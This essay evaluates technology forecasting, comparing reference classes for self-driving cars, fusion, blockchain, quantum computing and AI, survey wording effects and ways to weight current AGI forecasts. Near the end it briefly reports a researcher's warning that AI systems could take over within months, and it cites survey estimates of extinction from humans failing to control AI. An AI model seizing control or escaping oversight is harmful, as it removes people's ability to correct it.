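In their data, the logarithm of the cost of a transistor fell by 0.50 a year, with a typical shock of 0.24. With 20 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the formula gives 16.8, so the typical error is 0.24 × √16.8, or about 0.98. The forecast cost would be wrong by a factor of 2.7, but the cost falls about 150-fold in that time, so the error equals only two years of progress. For a technology that improves by 2% a year, with a shock of 0.035, which is typical at that speed, the same calculation gives an error of about seven years. Dates are therefore easier to forecast for technologies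 that improve fast.

Farmer and Lafond also tested the formula on past data. From each past year in their records, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the five yearly changes before it, making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew as the theory predicted the further ahead the forecasts went, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year.

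The weakness is that they chose the 53 technologies with hindsight, starting with 66 and dropping 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They note that American forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nuclear power and solar panels both went into practical use in the late 1950s, and nobody could have known then that the cost of solar would fall reliably and the cost of nuclear power would not.

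Other evidence on extrapolating trends is also mixed. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which both expert forecasts and trend lines underestimated how fast costs would fall. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in transport, new materials and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Chips may be a special case partly because, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out, the industry adopted Moore's law as its official roadmap, so companies were working to keep the trend going.

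### Five classes against five technologies

Comparing the classes requires a rule for each one that somebody could have applied in 2015. The rules, events and verdicts in the table are the author's judgements, made after the outcomes were known.

For computing trends, the rule is to extend the trend line of a measured quantity. For large engineering projects, it is to double the time the builders announced. For safety-regulated products, it is to allow about ten years for testing and approval, roughly what a new medicine needs after its first human trial, and then a gradual spread from place to place. For hyped technologies, it is to expect missed dates, a collapse of interest and a few survivors. For past AI predictions, it is to assume the goal will always be 20 years away, which in 2015 meant 2035.

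| Event | Outcome by late 2026 | Computing trends | Large engineering projects | Safety-regulated products | Hyped technologies | Past AI predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten American cities | Reached in 2026 | About 2020: too early | About 2025: nearly right | After 2025, city by city: right | Late, few survivors: right | About 2035: too late |
| Net electricity from fusion | Not yet | Early 2000s: wrong | 2023 to 2034: too early at the near end | Extra years for licences: untested | Missed dates: right | Does not apply |
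| Blockchain assets worth 10% of world GDP by 2025 | 2.5% | Nearly 200%: far too high | Company systems late or cancelled: right about those | Slowed by regulators: partly right | Most projects closed: right, but missed stablecoins | Does not apply |
| A quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 | Not yet | About 2050: right so far | Later than promised: right so far | Does not apply | Missed dates: right so far | Does not apply |
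| AI writes good essays, code and publishable proofs | Reached between 2023 and 2026 | During the 2020s: right | Late: wrong | Held up for approval: wrong | Collapse of interest: wrong | About 2035: too late |

The standard measure of progress in fusion is the plasma's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat. This number rose about as fast as computing power until the late 1990s, and extending that trend would have predicted power-plant conditions a few years later. It then stalled because further progress had to wait for ITER, the next big machine. For blockchain, the total value of bitcoin was about $40 million at the end of September 2011 and $3.4 billion four years later. Ten more years at that pace would have taken it past $200 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. The quantum computing date comes from Sevilla and Riedel's model, which used data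 up to 2020.

Doubling the announced time worked well for robotaxis. It was still too optimistic for Helion, since it would have predicted a pilot plant in 2023.

Treating every technology as hype gives the right answer for four of the five, more than any other reference class. But that answer is mostly "later than they say", which is as easy to get right as Brooks's "no earlier than" dates. It doesn't give a year or distinguish a product that is five years late from one that never comes, and it was wrong about AI, the technology that mattered most. Computing trends were right about AI and have been right so far about quantum computers, but were badly wrong about self-driving cars, fusion and blockchain.

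### Could anyone have chosen the class in advance?

Albright reported in 2002 that forecasts about computing and communications had come true much more often than forecasts about physical things. A forecaster who applied this as a rule in 2015 would have rightly distrusted the dates for fusion reactors and quantum hardware, but wrongly trusted the dates for blockchain, which is pure software.

The rule also wouldn't have helped much with AI, because Albright measured how accurate forecasts were, not how fast the technology moved. Someone who decided to trust software experts would have believed the 2016 survey's date of 2050 for the Putnam competition, which was 25 years too late.

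A stricter rule is to use a trend only if the event being forecast is a point on a measured trend line. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast passed this test. In 2015 there were measured trends for chip speed and image-recognition errors, but none for writing history essays or proving theorems. A forecaster who followed the rule would have had to answer "unknown" about the abilities that surprised people most. That answer would have been honest, and better than a confident forecast of 2050.

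Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether a goal needs grind or insight. Grind is a large amount of work of a known kind, and managers can estimate how long it will take fairly well, especially for projects that aren't their own. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet, and its date is almost impossible to predict. The distinction is sound but hard to apply in advance. Companies in 2015 treated driverless cars as grind and still missed their dates by years.

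Forecasters of deployment would have done better to ask how much people must build, license or agree on before a technology can spread. A robotaxi company needs cars, depots and permission in each new city. A power company needs a plant, and TradeLens needed most of the shipping industry to join. A chatbot needed only the phones and computers people already owned, and a stablecoin needed little more than a wallet app. This test sorts all five technologies correctly, but such a test is easy to find after seeing the outcomes. The best evidence that someone could have used it at the time is Todd Litman's forecast, which compared self-driving cars with earlier car features and came much closer than RethinkX's.

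### Is AI a computing trend or a hyped technology?

People who put AI in the same reference class as computing argue that its inputs follow measurable trends. Kurzweil made this argument in the 1990s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues more carefully that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. The 2022 tournament offers some support, since individual superforecasters couldn't beat a rule that extended current trends.

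Computing power is an input, however, and no trend line shows which abilities a given amount of it will produce. Armstrong and Sotala objected in 2012 that "Moore's law, hence AI" works only if no new idea is needed. At least one was needed, the network design published in 2017, and it came early enough to prove right the people who had assumed it would. The same reasoning gave wrong answers about laundry and driverless cars, which also use computers. Luu found that only 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions were accurate, and that Kaku had assumed exponential progress in quantum technology, computers and biotechnology.

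Extrapolating from test scores is more direct, but it can also mislead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts made when the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 72%. Forecasters reasoned that scores usually move quickly through the steep part of the curve and predicted about 90% by the end of 2025. The best models reached about 80%.

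In 2015, people who grouped AI with other hyped technologies could point to the collapses in AI funding in the 1970s and around 1990, and to predictions whose dates kept moving back. They were right about a lot. Most robotaxi companies closed, hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and home robots still can't do much.

They were wrong to treat excitement as evidence that a technology won't work. Investors were just as excited about the internet in 1999, and it kept growing through the crash even though most of the new companies failed. In AI's case, the excitement of 2015 followed a measured improvement, because programs had cut their errors in recognising images several-fold in a few years. The class of failed predictions also contains few from pessimists. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert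 Dreyfus's criticism of AI alongside the optimists' promises, but sceptics rarely date their claims, so those claims are seldom counted as misses.

A forecaster who couldn't decide between the classes could have averaged them. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2015 someone gave AI a 40% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026 if it behaved like a computing trend and a 2% chance if it behaved like a hyped technology. Equal weights give 21%. After the event happened, that forecast's Brier score is 0.62, which is poor but better than the 0.90 for the 5% that researchers gave in 2016. If the event hadn't happened, 21% would have scored 0.04 and 5% would have scored 0.0025, so taking the computing class seriously would have worsened the score only slightly.

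## How the wording of a question changed the forecast

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades, as can the choice of reference class. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, randomly chosen groups received different versions of the same question, so the effect of wording could be measured.

### Two experiments inside one survey

The first experiment varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years within which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on a rising curve of probability over time, so someone with a settled view should describe the same curve either way.

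The second experiment changed the event that respondents were asked to forecast. Most respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, would arrive. A smaller group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Forecasts should therefore put full automation of labor no later than HLMI.

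Respondents put it decades earlier. In the fitted and averaged curves of Grace and colleagues, all tasks had a 50% chance within 45 years and all occupations within 122. The table gives the raw medians for 2016, which AI Impacts published, and for the 2023 survey, from Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Event | Years to a 50% chance, 2016 | Years to a 50% chance, 2023 | Chance within 20 years, 2016 | Chance within 20 years, 2023 |
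|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 40 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 90 | 70 | 0.01% | 2% |

In 2016, the median chance of machines outperforming people within 20 years was a thousand times higher when the question was about tasks rather than occupations. The form of the answer had a smaller effect. In 2023, people asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 20 years away, while people asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

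Both effects appeared again in later surveys. On the averaged curves, the gap between tasks and occupations was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that no statistical analysis supported the difference between the two forms of answer, but the 2016 paper's supplement includes a regression in which people who named years gave dates about 29% closer (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence alone, but Zhang and colleagues found a 57% difference in their 2019 survey, and the effect appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

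### Why nearly the same question got different answers

The order of the questions may explain much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents gave estimates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave an estimate for that too. In 2016 the median for that last job was 100 years. Someone who has just answered 100 years for one job can hardly answer 40 for all jobs. No such questions came before the one about tasks.

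Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause and list other possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may forecast adoption by mistake. A survey could test whether the preliminary list made the difference by asking about all occupations without it.

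The respondents were poor judges of which jobs would be hard to automate, so the later dates aren't necessarily more reliable just because people gave them after thinking about real jobs. In 2023 the jobs they expected to be automated last fell most often in the category "Computer and Mathematical", where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

The word "task" does not always make automation look closer. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how labour economists must choose between rating whole occupations and rating the tasks within them. Frey and Osborne's estimate of jobs at risk shrank when other researchers looked at tasks.

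Readers mostly hear about the earlier of the survey's two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 works citing the 2023 survey. Six gave only the earlier date, which is for tasks, one gave both dates and the other 13 gave neither. He proposes pooling the answers to both wordings, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has only moderate confidence in pooling, and if one wording is much worse than the other, the pooled date includes half of the worse one's error.

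Wording also affected answers about risk. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and a separate group gave a 10% chance that it would do so because humans failed to control it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

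### Did either form of answer forecast better?

We can now use some of the 2016 tasks to check which form of answer was more accurate over ten years. For the people who named years, we can estimate the ten-year probability their answers imply by drawing straight lines between their median dates.

| Tasks | Achieved | Brier score, people who named years | Brier score, people who gave probabilities |
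|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in language, code and mathematics | 8 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Laundry, LEGO, the running race and StarCraft | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

People who named years implied a 65% chance that AI could write a good school essay, compared with 25% from the other group, and AI went on to do it. But people who named years also implied a 90% chance that AI could fold laundry, compared with 55%. Naming years produced more optimistic forecasts, which were more accurate where AI advanced quickly and less accurate where it didn't. The results for thirteen tasks give no reason to prefer either form in general, so averaging the two, as Grace and colleagues do, is sensible.

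### Four wordings across the five technologies

The survey experiments covered only what machines could do. Forecasters of the 2010s also predicted products on sale, market shares and changes in society. The table shows one forecast of each kind beside its outcome. A dash means that none of the forecasts above fits.

| Wording | Self-driving cars | Fusion | Blockchain | Quantum computing | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
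| First demonstration | Hands-free drive across America: about 8 years late | Ignition at NIF: 10 years late | First tax collected by blockchain: 4 or 5 years early, if Ohio counts | Beating ordinary computers at one task: 2 years late | Matching the best Putnam entrants: 25 years early |
| Product in use or on sale | A car to buy by 2019: at least 7 years late | Lockheed's reactor by 2024: at least 2 years late | ASX's settlement system by 2021: cancelled | Commercial uses by 2022: experts were still waiting for them in 2024, so at least 2 years late | A chatbot with long-term context by 2025: on time or late, depending on the judge |
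| Share of a market | 95% of American car travel by about 2030: roughly 0.005% so far | – | 10% of world GDP by 2025: 2.5% | – | – |
| General social change | Households stop buying cars by about 2030: no sign of it | – | Trusted institutions become unnecessary, no date: they remain | "Mainstream" by 2023: not scorable | No need for new radiologists by 2021 to 2026: a shortage |

Forecasts of first demonstrations ranged from 25 years early to ten years late. Nearly all the other forecasts predicted too much too soon. The two forecasts of market share were proportionally the furthest off, though the one for cars has about four years left.

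None of these forecasters predicted how fast people would adopt chatbots. A correct forecast of ChatGPT's growth would have looked absurd in 2016, so forecasters don't necessarily expect adoption too early.

### What adoption adds

Google gave its first driverless ride in 2015, the public could hail one in 2020, and Waymo reached ten cities in 2026. A forecast that gave the correct year for the first ride would have been 11 years too early for service in ten cities.

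Part of the delay arises because a service needs several things to be ready at once. Suppose it needs reliable technology, an affordable price, legal permission and enough factory capacity by a certain date. A forecaster who gives each of the four an 80% chance of being ready, and treats them as independent, should give the service only a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance. People who picture the finished product tend to assume all four are in place.

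Replacing old equipment also takes time. Americans own nearly 300 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years even if every new one were self-driving from now on. RethinkX avoided this limit by assuming that people would change their habits and give up their own cars.

A capability forecast deliberately leaves out adoption. Researchers answering the HLMI question were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", which is reasonable because they know more about algorithms than about factories or law. But readers go wrong when they treat the answer as a date for unemployment. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five well-known predictions as settled and marks one as a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The misses include predictions that radiologists would become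 obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but also a capability forecast, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

### Settling a loose forecast afterwards

When a forecast uses a loose term, both sides can claim to have been right without misreporting anything. Whether a Waymo is "driverless" depends on whether remote helpers count as drivers, and the blockchain share of GDP depends on whether one counts the value people store on blockchains or the value they send. On "mainstream" quantum computing, an optimist can point to university courses and machines that anyone can use over the internet, while a sceptic can point to the lack of commercial uses.

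The same thing is happening with newer forecasts. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition. The report has a good rule that its older predictions with several conditions must meet all of them to count as correct, but the rule can't help with a prediction that has no conditions.

A definition can also be clear but impossible for outsiders to check. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. Only the company could know whether it had reached that point, and even it might not, since it never has to make the choice.

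Loose wording may also make a forecast look more accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of AI progress. They estimated that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raising the estimate to about 75%, but judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. The events described may have kept up better than the measured quantities, or descriptive predictions may be easier to satisfy than numerical ones.

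One remedy is to name the judges in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and asked members to predict what share of the panel would pick each description in 2030. The average prediction for "rapid" was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism. A predicted share can be very different from a probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would pick "rapid", the chance of "rapid" coming first among the three options would be zero.

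### A checklist for a question that can be scored

1. Name an event that an outsider can observe, and the source that will settle it.
2. Say whether one demonstration is enough or, if not, how much use is.
3. Replace adjectives with numbers that somebody can measure. A number alone isn't enough. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions a panel's forecast that 47% of dishwashing time could be automated within ten years, and asks what that would mean.
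4. Decide the awkward cases beforehand, such as trials, safety drivers and remote helpers.
5. If there are several conditions, require all of them.
6. Ask for probabilities at several dates. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event forecast for July 7 that happens on July 14. With a single deadline, a forecaster who was a week out scores as badly as one who was a decade out.
7. Put the question in two forms to different people, and publish both results in the words of the question.

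The forecast "Self-driving cars by 2021" fails nearly every test. A version that passes the first five might read: "By December 31, 2021, members of the public will be able to buy rides in at least three American cities of over 500,000 people, with no employee in the car, according to state regulators. Remote advice is allowed and remote steering is not." This did not happen, so a forecaster who had given it a 40% chance would have received a Brier score of 0.16.

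A strictly worded question can exclude outcomes people cared about, as the quantum survey's 24-hour limit might. Adding a second, looser question is an easy safeguard.

### Is it the wording or the technology?

One could object that wording explains little once the technology is known. The table's forecasts of first demonstrations share a wording but differ by 35 years, and most of that difference is between software and large machines. We can't settle this from the table, because companies mostly predicted products and researchers mostly predicted demonstrations, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of who made the forecast.

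In the survey experiments, the organisers randomly assigned different wordings of a question about the same technology, and the predicted dates differed by about 70 years or more. This shows that wording changes what people predict, but it doesn't show whether wording affects accuracy beyond the effect of the technology itself. The thirteen tasks suggest that the technology determines which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

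Japan's 2015 expert survey may make it possible to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the technology. The same experts gave two dates for each technology, one for its realization and one for its use. As those dates pass, researchers could compare the two errors topic by topic. If the dates for use slip further than the dates for realization, wording has an effect beyond that of the technology. If both slip by similar amounts, wording has little effect. The comparison needs many topics, because a single breakthrough or failure moves both dates for a technology at once.

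## How much weight each kind of AI forecast deserves now

Company leaders, researchers and tournament forecasters all publish dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their records give some idea of how far to trust them. In the table, "too early" means the forecast date came before the event, and "too late" means it came after. The order is a judgement about how much a reader can learn from each record. Forecasters who gave probabilities and have many scored cases come first, even if they made large errors, because readers know what those errors look like.

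| Kind of forecaster | Usual error | Probabilities? | Scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend lines | No consistent direction; far too early for fusion and blockchain | Sometimes, as a range | 6,391 test forecasts for 53 technologies |
| Tournament forecasters | Too late on AI since 2022, too early on driverless cars and climate technology | Yes | 152 AI questions on Metaculus, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament |
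| Domain experts | Too late on AI, but by less; too early on climate technology, by more | Yes | The same 38 questions and one quantum forecast |
| AI researchers | Too late on text, code and mathematics, too early on physical work | Yes | 32 tasks in 2023, 13 of them again in 2026 |
| Lone sceptics | About right on machines, too late on chatbots | Rarely | 34 dates from Rodney Brooks |
| Lone enthusiasts | Too early | Rarely | 59 to 147 predictions from Ray Kurzweil, depending on who counts |
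| Project managers | Too early, by a decade or more in fusion | No | 6 dates from 3 projects |
| Company leaders | Too early | No | 19 dates for cars and fusion, one clearly met |
| Executives and analysts | Too early | Only shares of respondents | About 9 |

Assessments of a forecaster can change as more deadlines pass. In 2023, the Asterisk essay *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the forecasts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers "just right" overall, but that judgment no longer holds for writing, code or mathematics.

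The row for company leaders is also weak evidence about AI, because all 19 dates are for cars and reactors. When Todd scored recent AI forecasts, he found company leaders only slightly too early. Events they had promised in six months mostly took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger gives the loudest predictions a poor score, with four of five missed, but it counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. The two scores differ mostly because Todd's allows more lateness.

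### What forecasters expect in late 2026

| Source and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029, no probability |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 2050 is the median year |
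| Same panel, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | Machines can do every occupation | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus crowd, 2025 | Systems pass the tests listed in the platform's AGI questions | About 2030 |

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that earlier in 2026 he had given a window of three to five years, though outlets disagree about his previous figures. In May, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported a forecast of four years or sooner.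 On these figures, his window moved from about 2029–2031 to 2028–2029 within a year, while the start date of the fusion project ITER moved later.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, told the broadcaster Hannah Fry in an interview that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In November 2026 he put the chance before 2028 above 50%, provisionally 65%, the news site Digg reported.

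Legg has kept nearly the same date since 2011, but his confidence has risen a great deal. At the end of 2011, his curve gave a 50% chance of human-level AI before December 2026 and about a 57% chance before 2028. Since Legg still treats the event as being in the future, the old curve now leaves 7 points out of the remaining 50, or about a 15% chance, for the 13 months before 2028. His 65% is more than four times that, assuming that in 2011 he used "human-level AI" to mean minimal AGI. He must therefore be relying much more on recent progress than on his old forecast.

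The panel's target is much more demanding, because AI has to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, and more than half of the panel has to agree that it does. The widely quoted date of 2050 assumes that this happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the chances without that assumption, which are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two dates reaches 50% in about 2057. That year is approximate because medians of separate questions don't multiply exactly, but the panel is more cautious than the 2050 date suggests.

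The survey of AI researchers is harder to summarise because its dates depend so much on how the questions were worded. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the answers from the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The dates in the table come from the larger 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues reported. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, so that forecast can first be checked within about a year. If no such machine exists by then, their score will hardly change, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

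AI has already overtaken one forecast from the 2024 round. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054, a few years later than the 2023 respondents had said. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came in November 2026.

Metaculus has two AGI questions with written criteria, one for "weak" AGI and a stricter one that includes a robot assembling a model car. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the crowd's forecasts for such questions fell from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. Researchers at RAND had language models draft most of the report, then checked the text themselves. A shift that large shows that the forecasters respond to news, but it also means that for most of the time the questions have been open, the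 crowd gave dates it has since abandoned.

Enthusiasts and worried researchers now forecast even earlier dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

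### Do they disagree about the date or the target?

Many of these forecasts could come true together. In 2027, a system might do the desk work that most people do, then meet Hassabis's standard in 2029, and still not outperform the top 10% of accountants, lawyers and engineers at 90% of their work until the 2040s. Legg expects full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

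Definitions explain only part of the disagreement, though. Hassabis's test with general relativity sounds much like Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives around 2028, Legg's gap between minimal and full AGI puts full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, while Hassabis expects it in 2028 or 2029. The two men founded the same company and presumably see much of the same unpublished evidence. Legg may have shortened his estimate of the gap since that interview. But the RAND researchers describe a wider pattern in which colleagues look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about dates.

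Questions about a fixed measurement avoid the problem of definition, and the panel answered one of these too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the panel began its survey on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecasts weren't yet wrong, but in less than three weeks the record had risen by about 85% of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

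### A worked example of weighting

In this invented example, a reader wants to estimate the chance of some AI event by 2030. An AI executive gives 65%, a survey of researchers gives 30%, and a group of superforecasters gives 10%. The reader distrusts the executive's motives, so they give that forecast a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each.

One way to combine forecasts is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 10% chance −2.20 and a 90% chance +2.20. Averaging log-odds gives confident forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. For example, changing one forecast from 10% to 1% lowers its log-odds a lot but hardly changes a plain average of probabilities.

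The three forecasts become 0.62, −0.85 and −2.20. The weighted average is

0.2 × 0.62 + 0.4 × (−0.85) + 0.4 × (−2.20) ≈ −1.09

Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^1.09), or about 25%. A plain weighted average of the probabilities would have given 29%.

The reader now remembers that superforecasters underestimated AI in 2022 and raises their log-odds by 1, which multiplies their odds by about 2.7. The superforecasters' 10% becomes 23%, and the combined forecast rises to about 33%. Raising the executive's weight to 0.4 instead, and cutting the others to 0.3, would have had almost the same effect, giving 34%. An unstated correction to one source can therefore change the combined forecast as much as openly doubling the executive's weight.

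The example gives no reason to set the correction to 1. The 2022 tournament can't determine its size either, because all four of the AI outcomes in question happened. With four successes out of four, a larger correction always fits better, so the best fit is infinite.

The 2016 survey of researchers is more useful because it includes failures too. One can correct its ten-year forecasts by adding the same number to the log-odds of each, chosen so that the expected number of successes equals the actual number. For the nine tasks in language, code and mathematics, the researchers expected about three successes and there were eight, so the correction is +4.4. For laundry, LEGO, the running robot and StarCraft, they expected about two and there was one, so the correction is −1.3. For all 13 tasks together, it is +1.9.

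| Correction to the superforecasters' log-odds | Their 10% becomes | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3, as for the physical tasks and StarCraft | 3% | 17% |
| None | 10% | 25% |
| +1 | 23% | 33% |
| +1.9, as for all 13 tasks | 43% | 42% |
| +4.4, as for language, code and mathematics | 90% | 66% |

The combined forecast ranges from 17% to 66% even though the three sources' forecasts stay the same. The researchers' errors may not apply to superforecasters, and the eight successes owe a lot to large language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to eight. A correction of +4.4 would be reckless for most questions. But a reader who makes no correction is assuming that past errors on AI won't recur.

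A correction for past errors can also go too far if the forecasters have already adjusted for them. In 2022 superforecasters gave each of the AI outcomes a lower probability than the experts did. By spring 2026 they expected both AGI and eight-hour software tasks earlier than the experts did, with the software tasks in 2028 rather than 2030. Todd, whose own forecasts in early 2025 were too slow, says he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of that year. He had assumed that progress would fall back to its older, slower trend, and he had treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. The panel's forecast for METR's measure suggests that the wider group had only partly corrected itself.

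### The case for discounting and the case against

People who judge AI forecasts by the record of self-driving cars, fusion and blockchain have good reason to discount company leaders' predictions and expect slow deployment. Leaders have products to sell, their dates slipped for years, and even working machines spread slowly. Recent economic evidence supports this view. Todd found that AI had produced no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the panel's first results and contrasts the median expert's forecast of 2% growth in white-collar employment by 2030 with some industry leaders' predictions of overall unemployment of at least 10% to 20%.

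Even the experts may be too hopeful about deployment. The median expert on the panel expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The share would have to double every year for six years. Waymo is opening in new cities, but its driverless rides in California, where it is strongest, grew by only 50% in the year to September 2026.

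Careful forecasters have underestimated what AI can do. In late 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030, and it did so within a year. Todd gave a 7% chance to a similar event by December 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off". He says that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Automatically discounting executives' forecasts would have made Schmidt's less accurate.

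Much the same happened with forecasting itself. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's median dates for AI beating superforecasters on its ForecastBench test, which were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In July the institute judged that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, for much the same reasons that Good Judgment gave after the July result. That is a fair point about what the milestone means, but even the superforecasters, whose median date was the earliest, expected it later than now seems likely.

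It is better to discount a forecast according to the event it predicts than according to who makes it. A discount based only on the speaker would repeat the mistake of 2016, when most researchers treated mathematics as decades away for AI. Forecasts of events that need fleets, factories, permits or changes in how firms work deserve a large discount, whoever makes them. Forecasts of what a laboratory can get a model to do on a computer deserve a small one, and careful forecasters' dates for these may need to be earlier.

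The rule has exceptions. People can adopt software quickly when it needs nothing new, and forecasters underestimated this kind of deployment too, in both revenue and use. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

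Forecasters did not always underestimate test scores, either. Epoch AI collected forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but too high on SWE-bench Verified. Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

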